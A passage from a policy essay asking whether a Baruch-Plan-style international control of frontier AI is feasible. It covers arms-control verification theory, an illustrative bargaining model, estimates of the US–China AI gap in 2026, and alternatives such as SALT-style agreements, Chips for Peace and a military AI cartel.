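According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues make the weaker claim that a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would be and how restraint would benefit them all.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe come closer to calling it impossible, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses overlap so much that nobody could verify a limit without exposing economic or military secrets. The argument draws on their earlier theory of how such overlap affects cooperation between states (*Dual Use Deception*, 2023). An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's tanks and aircraft,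 but one checking an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. They expect this barrier to remain "regardless of political conditions".

Vaynman and Volpe make a strong claim, but it concerns treaties that have to tell military AI from civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't require that distinction, which is why the proposals for an international monopoly and for chip consolidation rely on such limits. Inspectors enforcing a limit would still see things that a data centre's owner wanted to hide, but they would have less reason to open the models. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the United States and China will reach the main milestones at nearly the same time, so their argument isn't about a leader giving up a lead. They do expect rivals to agree on something, since they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies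 that would keep military AI systems recognisable.

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) reaches the stronger conclusion for a different reason. The argument is that meaningful arms control of any kind is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order, while China and Russia want to overturn it. But Washington and Moscow had opposing aims throughout the Cold War and still signed treaties that limited their missiles, so opposing aims do not make arms control impossible.

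### Why arms control is rare

In an earlier paper on monitoring, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two states would run an expensive arms race when they could in principle agree on the settlement it would have produced and save the money. They argue that states refuse to give inspectors enough access to prove compliance because of what else the inspectors would learn. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by granting the access.

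In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. A deal requires inspections that are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but that do not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep its word. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no deal. If inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however quickly that state could arm.

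That result is awkward for the critics, because it makes their case depend heavily on monitoring. A decisive weapon makes cheating more tempting, but in the model more inspection can always offset that if the inspection itself is harmless. But the model also requires both sides to know how each would fare in a conflict, and in 1946 they did not.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases, which include almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they found to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other countries unconvinced that the programmes had ended, and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while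 France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

The first Cold War talks on strategic arms succeeded once the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor each other well enough from outside. Talks on medium-range missiles failed at first and succeeded later, after the two governments had come to see inspections as less dangerous.

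So the theory explains why agreements are rare without implying that they are impossible. Inspections are safer when the activity is large, happens at few sites and has few other secrets near it. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a ban on producing bomb material, which is easier to inspect than a ban on turning the material into weapons, which a state could do quickly at many military bases. Large AI training runs are more like producing bomb material in this respect. But a data centre also holds other secrets, including a company's models, its customers' data and perhaps military work. Inspection is also riskier for a closed state than for one with a free press and privately owned sites, so the same inspections would probably put China at more risk than the United States.

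A treaty's aim also affects how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, which was the Baruch Plan's aim, because a few hidden bombs would matter less. An AI treaty that left both sides with capable models could work with more uncertainty about compliance, unless a single hidden training run could produce superintelligence.

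### The bargain in numbers

Invented numbers can illustrate when a leader might accept a deal. Suppose a sole lead in advanced AI is worth 100 to the country that gets it, and losing control of AI is worth -100 to each side. A deal is worth 80 in total, which the two sides can divide as they like. It is worth less than the lead because both develop AI more slowly and have to put up with inspectors. Racing itself doesn't reduce either side's payoff, and the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning.

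With no risk of losing control, the leader expects 70 from racing and the follower expects 30. Their total is 100, so no deal that divides 80 between them can give each as much as racing would. With a 10 percent risk, somebody wins the race only nine times in ten, so the leader's 70 falls to 63, and its expected loss of 10 from losing control reduces that to 53. The follower's 30 falls to 17 in the same way. Together they now expect 70 from racing, which is less than 80, so a deal is possible.

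Overconfidence can eliminate the room for a deal again. If the leader thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and the follower thinks it has a 50 percent chance, their estimates add up to 130 percent, so at least one is wrong. But each side acts on its own estimate. The leader expects 62 and the follower expects 35, for a total of 97, and neither will settle for what the other can offer.

| Situation | Leader expects from racing | Follower expects from racing | Total | Is a deal worth 80 possible? |
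|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of losing control | 70 | 30 | 100 | No |
| 10 percent risk | 53 | 17 | 70 | Yes |
| 10 percent risk, both sides overconfident | 62 | 35 | 97 | No |
| Leader sees a 2 percent risk, follower sees 10 | 66.6 | 17 | 83.6 | No |
| 10 percent risk, inspections help the leader | 66.5 | 17 | 83.5 | No |
| 10 percent risk, both overconfident, sole lead worth only 80 | 47.6 | 26 | 73.6 | Yes |

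A deal becomes possible at a risk of about 7 percent if the estimates are accurate, but only at about 15 percent if they are overconfident.

The row on inspections is a simple version of Coe and Vaynman's problem. Suppose inspectors in the follower's data centres learn things that would raise the leader's chance of winning to 85 percent. The leader could then expect 66.5 if it walked out and raced, while the follower could have had 17 by never letting the inspectors in. Together these come to 83.5, which is more than the deal can provide, so the deal would fail. If the leader's chance rose only to 75 percent, the total would be 74.5 and the deal would survive.

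In this arithmetic, a country's lead determines its share of a deal and does not by itself prevent one. With a 10 percent risk and accurate estimates, the leader needs at least 53 of the 80 and the follower at least 17, which leaves 10 to bargain over. The follower would end up worse off than the leader, but no worse off than it expects to be if it races. The premise that followers will not accept inferiority is therefore too simple, since they may accept it when the alternative is worse.

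The two sides can still disagree over how to divide the remaining 10. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes the conflict between the shared gains from cooperation and each side's wish for the best terms. The details of verification matter only once both governments are open to a deal. The illustration also assumes that the deal will last. If the leader could use its 53 to take the rest later, the follower would be right to refuse.

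The assumption that racing uses up no resources favours the critics. If each side used up 15 in the race, they would together expect only 70 even without any danger, and a deal would be worth making just to save those resources.

### Two confident governments

The governments of 1946 look a lot like the overconfident pair. Zaidi and Dafoe find that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead and were sure the United States would keep its lead for that long. In a 1948 magazine article, a year before the Soviet atomic test, Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The US Air Force dismissed Berlin press reports of November 1946 that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29, the American bomber that had carried the atomic bombs to Japan. It began to worry in 1947, when three copies appeared at an air display.

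Stalin was confident too. He expected to catch up or to offset the bomb in other ways, such as with larger conventional forces. He doesn't seem to have feared the weapon or an arms race.

If that is right, the failure of 1946 is weak evidence about what a leader would do if it feared the race. Neither government thought racing would go badly for it, so neither had much reason to make concessions to avoid a race.

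Better information might therefore help with AI. In her chapter of the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities, and that a faster and more open race would give them more consistent expectations. More consistent expectations would bring the 1.3 in the illustration closer to 1. But Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Cutting corners would also make a deal more attractive by raising the risk of losing control, but nobody should want to reach an agreement that way.

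### How much can one failure prove?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. These included the problems of stages and monitoring, weak support in Washington, and Stalin's commitment from August 1945 to building his own bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union were also quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Even a signed agreement might soon have broken down. Zaidi and Dafoe don't think clearer or better-informed policymaking would have been enough to save the plan.

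They can imagine success only in very different circumstances. The Soviet Union might have been content to be the junior power, or the two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. A symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if they had been roughly equal in both conventional and nuclear forces. Leaders might have cared far more about the distant future. Or the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats, though that would hardly be negotiation.

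Any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks a cleverer plan would have worked, but it also limits what critics can conclude, because the outcome doesn't show which of those causes would matter elsewhere. Stalin would probably have rejected even a plan with perfectly balanced stages. The 1946 negotiations therefore never tested whether a follower that wanted an agreement would accept a good sequence, or whether the United States would have carried out the last step.

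The failure of 1946 is a single case, so it cannot prove that a leader can never negotiate away its lead. Critics have better evidence in the wider record that Coe and Vaynman assembled. The conflict between transparency and security recurs there across different weapons, countries and decades, although the record also includes successes.

Today's circumstances are more favorable to an agreement in some ways and less in others. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers of the 1940s had less information about each other than today's do, and that their incompatible economic systems made their relationship more zero-sum. But the United States and the Soviet Union had just fought on the same side in a catastrophic war, and the public had seen what the new weapon could do.

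### Could a better plan have avoided the problem?

Some defenders of international control blame Baruch for his additions to the consultants' plan, especially the removal of the veto over punishments, which he could have left out. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued at the time that the veto hardly mattered, because if international control broke down, cooperation in the United Nations would break down with it. Wallace made a similar argument in September 1946, saying that if a country violated the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by going to war. But Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Baruch had insisted so publicly on removing the veto that he had little room to compromise.

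A great power might find an AI treaty easier to sign if it left out automatic penalties and kept the veto, but these changes would not solve the main problem. The first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, was about the stages, which let the United States go on making bombs through most of the transition. The consultants' version had the same weakness.

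Changing how cooperation is rewarded might help more. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, thinks that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union's main reward, American disarmament, would have come last and all at once. An AI treaty could give the follower benefits at every stage, such as access to models or a share of the profits, and end them if it cheated. Mueller also warns that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while making it more capable of attack. A leader could limit this risk by sharing services that it can withdraw and keeping the models themselves.

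The leader may also be able to keep part of its lead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage. It cites the 1972 treaty on missile defences, whose supporters advanced all three. A government might therefore sign a treaty because it expects to gain from it, which weakens the premise that leaders will not move first. But a treaty that preserves more of the leader's advantage will look more like the Baruch Plan to the follower.

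### A danger to the owner

The American bomb mainly endangered other countries, but an AI system that people could not control would also endanger the country that built it. A leader would therefore have a reason to slow down even if it were certain to win. This is the best reason to expect a different result from 1946, and it is the only difference between the first two rows of the illustration.

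Brundage thinks that competition is already leading AI companies to neglect safety and that the consequences will become more serious as the systems improve. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents with AI to be harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI, unlike a bomb or a power plant, is a complex system that adapts. They also identify the weakness in this reply, which is that the risks of AI accidents are harder to see and depend more on theory, and some of them sound far-fetched. Governments may have to decide before there is any equivalent of Hiroshima.

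Even if the danger is real, the leader will not agree to a deal unless it believes in the danger. In the illustration, a follower that sees a 10 percent risk cannot reach a deal with a leader that sees a 2 percent risk. The leader is also the country most likely to be complacent, because it may trust its own engineers, think the danger comes from a careless rival, and conclude that it should extend its lead.

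### Does agreement require mutual vulnerability?

According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues stress both the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and their shared wish to stop the weapons from spreading when they contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* traces that wish to a prediction by the American defence secretary that as many as eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. The superpowers formed a tacit partnership to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

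The comparison is useful but does not test the critics' argument, because the treaty mainly restricted other countries and did not require either superpower to give up its weapons. The equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous systems from everyone else while they continued to compete with each other. That might well be easier to negotiate than a new Baruch Plan, but it would not limit the race between them.

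Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in AI's strategic value like the one nuclear weapons reached, so it is also unclear whether AI rivals would ever reach a similar balance.

But the nuclear balance still exists. James Fearon argues in the 2025 collection that AGI would neither let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike nor provide a perfect defence against them. He says nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep critical systems off computer networks. Even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade another nuclear power, whereas the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an invasion in 1946.

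If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI is less dangerous than falling behind on the bomb was, and winning is worth less. In the illustration, cutting the value of a sole lead from 100 to 80 makes a deal possible again even when both sides are overconfident, as long as the value of the deal itself doesn't change.

But governments would have to believe it. Mueller points out that they act on what they expect a technology to do, and he advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI. He admits that the American government has fairly little influence over this, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

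### Are chips easier to verify than bombs were?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most direct reply on monitoring. Baker studied treaties that stop the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on testing. The strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure. That record is limited evidence of reliability, because there were few known attempts at serious cheating and undiscovered violations would not appear in it. Weaker systems did fail. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

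States also gave up more secrecy than the critics' argument suggests. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker infers that states could also tolerate disclosing the locations of data centres.

Baker proposes using mechanisms on the chips themselves to check how developers train large models. Two preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways of checking the hardware without exposing the data and software on it. Governments would also have to set up a limited system early, with legal powers that they could quickly extend. The strongest nuclear verification systems all developed from weaker ones. International inspections covered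 research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

If the hardware could prove compliance and reveal almost nothing else, it would pass both of Coe and Vaynman's tests, and much of the case that a leader cannot negotiate away its lead would disappear. But Baker's conclusion covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips and assumes that ordinary chips cannot be used to evade the rules. Baker also expects states to accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they give AI security a low priority, and leaves aside other reasons negotiations might fail.

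Later research, including Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate for verification, mostly supports this qualified optimism. Kimpson and colleagues' power meter is especially relevant to Coe and Vaynman's second test because it reveals little about the model. It still needs a trial in a real data centre.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the whole nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has no input like bomb material that some states can deny to others, and that its strategic value increases continuously instead of jumping when a country crosses a threshold. Their claim about inputs is too strong for new chips, since so few companies can make them, but it fits models that people can copy. If strategic value does increase continuously, states always have some temptation to cheat, but a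 small violation brings only a small gain. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a treaty could then work with less intrusive monitoring.

Nuclear verification systems took decades to become strong, and governments may not have that long to develop them for an AI treaty. But they can fund research on verification and test it in their own data centres before they agree on any limits. That work does not require the leader to give up its lead or the follower to accept being behind.

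## Does anyone hold a monopoly on frontier AI as the United States did on the bomb?

No country has a monopoly on frontier AI. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, but its best models are probably only months ahead. It also depends on other countries to make its chips, and private companies own most of what an international body would have to control. Both sides of the debate over the Baruch Plan tend to picture one country that has the technology and another that doesn't, which was true of the bomb in 1946 but not of AI.

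| | United States and Soviet Union, 1946 | United States and China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | Only the United States had plants making bomb material in quantity | The United States has about 75 percent of AI computing power and China about 15 percent |
| Best products | The United States had about seven bombs by December, and the Soviet Union was three years from its first test | Estimates of the American lead run from a few weeks to nine months |
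| Production | Plants on American soil | Mostly chip factories in Taiwan, using Dutch machines |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies |

### Who has the computing power?

The 75 and 15 percent figures come from Abecassis and colleagues, who proposed the bridge-power partnership in November 2025 and put the European Union's share at 5 percent. By their count, in October 2025 the United States had chips equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined.

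In July 2026 a United Nations panel of 40 experts reported nearly the same division, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). The panel estimated that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 percent, or about 90 percent together. It may have used the same data as Abecassis and colleagues, so its figures may not be independent confirmation.

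The Chinese total could also be much too low, since Scher and colleagues' highest estimate of smuggled H100s is more than four times the number counted. The gap in investment is smaller than the gap in chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite expected 2025 spending on AI infrastructure of over $300 billion by American companies and nearly $100 billion in China, although export controls limit what Chinese buyers can get for their money.

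A country can also stay fairly close to the frontier with a small share of computing power. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, although Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Computing power gives the United States a real advantage, but it doesn't exclude others the way the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford did.

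Chip production is harder to assign to one country. American companies design the leading chips but rely on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines to make them. The United States can use its influence over these suppliers to restrict sales to China. But it could not offer the factories to an international body the way it offered its own atomic plants in 1946, because they belong to foreign companies.

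### How many months behind are Chinese models?

In the latest estimate, published on 27 November, Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on copying put pressure on Chinese laboratories. Other estimates from 2026 are lower.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind.

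Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks and cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up.

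In tests of hacking, however, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. One test in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws on average. A government worried about its security should probably give these results more weight than a ranking of website design.

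An overall comparison falls in between. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, lists Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K3 at 158. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or four months. At that rate of two points a month, Kimi K3's five-point deficit comes to about two and a half months. This conversion is rough, and the comparison uses models from June and July, so it leaves out anything companies in either country have released since.

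Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap between American and Chinese models. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose American models scored 155 in February and 160 in April, and a Chinese model scored 158 in July. The gap is three months from the April model, five months from the February model, and just under four months using a straight line between the two American scores. To avoid picking one comparison, scaling01 prefers fitting smooth lines to the data.

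Most of this evidence is consistent with a lead of roughly two to nine months, depending on the task. None of it suggests a lead of several years, like the one most American officials thought they had in 1946.

### Would the gap last if the United States slowed down?

A gap in AI capability measured during a race may not predict what would happen under an agreement. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer separate the capability China gets from its own chips, researchers and data from the capability it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

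If the second part is large, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, and a seven-month lead might last much longer. If it is small and only the United States paused, China would catch up in about seven months.

Nobody has a good measure of how much Chinese AI progress depends on American models. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of extracting answers from its models. SCSP totals the allegations at more than 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts, but accepts that Chinese engineers have also made real advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from gains made by extraction. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that the borrowing goes both ways, with prominent American developers now building products on open Chinese models.

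The Soviet bomb programme also used American secrets, which the United States could not take back. A government that wants to preserve its AI lead during negotiations can at least restrict access to its newest models, but rivals will keep what they have already learned from older ones.

### What private ownership changes

The US government already owned the atomic plants that Baruch offered to put under international control. The first difference Zaidi and Dafoe list between nuclear technology and AI is that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies do most AI development.

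A government that wanted to hand frontier AI to an international body would first have to buy the companies, take them or regulate them.

Buying the companies that develop frontier AI would be very expensive. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so half of the company would cost about $875 billion. The €20 billion or so that Abecassis and colleagues count in European Union commitments to AI computing would buy a little over 1 percent of Anthropic. A buyer would also need several other companies, including Google, whose AI laboratory is part of a much larger business.

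Taking the companies would not necessarily be cheaper than buying them, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property. The companies are worth so much because investors expect them to build and sell ever better models. A treaty that stopped them would destroy part of that value, so shareholders would want the price from before the treaty and the government would prefer the price after it. In either case the staff could leave, and a laboratory without them would be worth much less to its new owner.

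Regulation avoids the purchase, and some company leaders now ask for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's November sequel proposes principles for legislation, including outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with an employee's access, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Two governments with such laws could bargain with each other, each promising to enforce a limit on its own companies. But the companies would keep the models and the data centres, an arrangement closer to the inspected national programmes that the consultants of 1946 distrusted than to the Atomic Development Authority.

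Company support may also be self-interested. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but he asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A slowdown that keeps every company in its present position benefits the leader, and the Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the stages in Baruch's plan.

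Private ownership is therefore a serious obstacle to an international monopoly and a smaller one to limits on training. The same is true in China, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are companies too, though Beijing can probably direct its companies more easily than Washington can.

### Which of the other differences have weakened?

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their list in 2021. Some of the differences are now smaller, and others have grown.

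In 2021 AI research was more international and public than atomic research had been. This is much less true at the frontier now. In Epoch AI's data, the amount of computation used to train most of the recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is unknown or a guess, while for many open Chinese models it is known with some confidence. Abecassis and colleagues write that the most advanced closed models have reportedly passed risk thresholds that require strong protection for their weights. More secrecy makes agreement harder because inspectors could expose more of what a company or government wants to hide.

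Between 1943 and 1951 only a few places had nuclear technology, and its economic value was unclear. AI was already an important industry in 2021, with lower barriers to entry. Training a leading model has since become so expensive that few organisations can do it, so this difference in access has narrowed at the frontier. Below the frontier it has grown, because open models are only about four months behind the leading ones. An agreement between two governments would have to cover the developers of open models too, or it would hold back the leaders while others caught up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei assumes "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

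The dangers of AI are still harder to see than those of the bomb. This gap has narrowed most for deliberate misuse, because government institutes can now count how many steps of a cyberattack a model completes. The danger of losing control of AI is still disputed. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which the technology has often changed by the time policymakers have the data they want. Clearer evidence should generally help negotiators, but evidence about cyberattacks may not, because a government that learns how well a model can attack networks may also want the model.

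AI's strategic value has shown no sign since 2021 of leveling off as that of nuclear weapons did, so both sides still have a reason to keep developing it. This distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons in the later Cold War more than in 1946, when neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a secure ability to retaliate and negotiators could not have relied on a balance that was still years away.

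AI accidents still look harder to manage than nuclear ones, and AI development is still harder to monitor from outside than nuclear development. Research on power meters and chip security has made monitoring slightly easier, but inspectors have not yet used these methods under a treaty.

Zaidi and Dafoe also argued that today's great powers have less opposed interests than those of the 1940s and know more about each other. The first claim looks weaker after several years of export controls and accusations of copying, but the second looks stronger, since British and American officials published their tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after its release. Chinese officials have no similar access to the weights of closed American models, but they can learn a good deal by using the models.

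### Does a narrow lead make a deal more likely?

One of the worst problems in 1946 was that the United States and the Soviet Union had different things to give up. A narrow lead in AI removes that problem, because the United States and China both train large models now and a limit on training could apply to both from the same day.

An agreement to limit training would not affect the United States and China equally, because the United States would still have more chips. Suppose each country broke the agreement and could use all the chips in Abecassis and colleagues' count on one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, at 40 percent utilisation. The United States would finish in 27 days and China in about four months. Neither could really combine so many scattered chips, but this gap is a reason China might ask for limits on data centres as well as on training.

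A short lead also leaves the United States with less to gain from acting alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. The same reasoning counts against plans for a coalition that would get far enough ahead to pause safely without China.

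The opposite reaction, that the rivalry is a reason not to slow down at all, is at least as common. Leavy (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei himself, in a passage Lifland quotes, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. When a rival is a few months behind, even a short pause could lose the lead, and the rival has an equally strong reason to think that one more effort will be enough to catch up.

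How a government reacts to a close rival depends mainly on how dangerous it thinks the race is, as in the earlier bargaining illustration. It will see a reason to negotiate if it fears losing control of AI, but a reason to hurry if it fears only the rival.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary, and each government can find a credible one that suggests it is winning. Axios reports that American leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates of a lead of 6 to 12 months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Kimi K3's five-point gap on Epoch AI's index also comes to about 3 percent, but the index has no natural zero, so it is hard to infer from the percentage how long catching up would take.

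## What do those who reject the Baruch model propose instead?

Many writers who doubt that a government would hand its best AI to an international body still want to restrain the AI race. Their proposals leave the technology with states and companies. Some start with a limited agreement that could grow later, while others rely on rival powers' ability to sabotage each other's projects. The most detailed proposal, from 2026, would let dozens of companies advance together while the United States and China could each destroy the other's computers.

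### Starting small, as in the SALT talks

In its 2024 essay, ControlAI contrasts the failed Baruch Plan with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced American–Soviet agreements in the 1970s. SALT did little to reduce existing arsenals, but ControlAI counts it as a success because it helped slow the arms race and led to treaties that went further. Each side monitored the other mostly with satellites, which ControlAI thinks gave the rivals a basis for trust.

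For AI, the first steps would be modest, such as shared standards and audits. ControlAI also wants an international organisation to fund safe uses of AI, so that every member has a stake in it and a say in how fast frontier AI advances. Stricter limits on dangerous systems would come later.

ControlAI probably gives the agreements too much credit for creating trust. Coe and Vaynman found that the talks succeeded once the two sides could monitor each other well enough from outside. Satellites could count missile silos, which made trust less necessary. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are doing.

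An AI version of SALT would therefore work best as a limit on the number of large data centres, but it would share one of SALT's weaknesses. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union then put several warheads on each missile. AI developers could similarly get more out of a fixed number of chips by improving their algorithms.

ControlAI now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which is a much bigger first step than its comparison with SALT recommended.

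### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe modelled his 2024 "Chips for Peace" framework on Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted countries with atomic technology to help others use it peacefully, and his initiative led to the creation of the IAEA. According to Hatz, states participating in Chips for Peace would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits broadly, and acting together to keep essential inputs, especially advanced chips, from states that stayed out.

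Eisenhower's offer was easier to accept than Baruch's because it gave countries something useful without requiring the great powers to disarm. O'Keefe's framework has a similar advantage, since the countries that control the chip supply could start it without China's consent, and none of them would have to give its AI companies to an international body.

Hatz mainly objects that a club of advanced states could deepen the division between rich and poor countries, as critics say the nuclear regime has done. Atoms for Peace also shows the risk of sharing. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. A club could limit this risk by sharing access to AI models instead of chips. But its members might be reluctant to slow their own companies while China remained free to develop AI as fast as it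 could.

Parts of the framework resemble current American policy, though the export controls on chips are older than O'Keefe's proposal. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that could let Washington build technical safeguards into other countries' AI infrastructure. But the deals are also a way to sell American chips and keep the Gulf from buying Chinese technology. They are between a supplier and its customers, whereas O'Keefe wants a group of states that all regulate their own developers.

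### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a smaller group with a narrower purpose, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on rules for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry cryptographic watermarks, run on special chips or isolated networks, and record their decisions so that people can audit them. Civilian systems would not need these features, so inspectors could tell the two apart.

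Vaynman and Volpe base this on Cold War history. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, where they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This made the weapons easy to recognise, though neither government had done it to help arms control. Vaynman and Volpe hope governments can deliberately do the same for AI.

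The cartel would spread its rules the way the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, does by requiring its customers to accept safeguards. A country that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the markings too. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year, and AI companies would not want to lose their military customers.

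A watermark helps an inspector recognise a declared system, but a government planning to cheat would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe themselves warn that AI could let armed forces convert civilian systems to military use in hours. They also admit that the cartel would work only if secret leads were short, cheating brought limited gains, and the rules did not expose valuable company secrets. Harack and colleagues expect "severe political challenges" for detailed rules on AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons.

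The cartel would also not stop a company from losing control of a civilian model. It might make an ordinary arms race easier to manage, but it would offer little protection if one country can gain a decisive advantage.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

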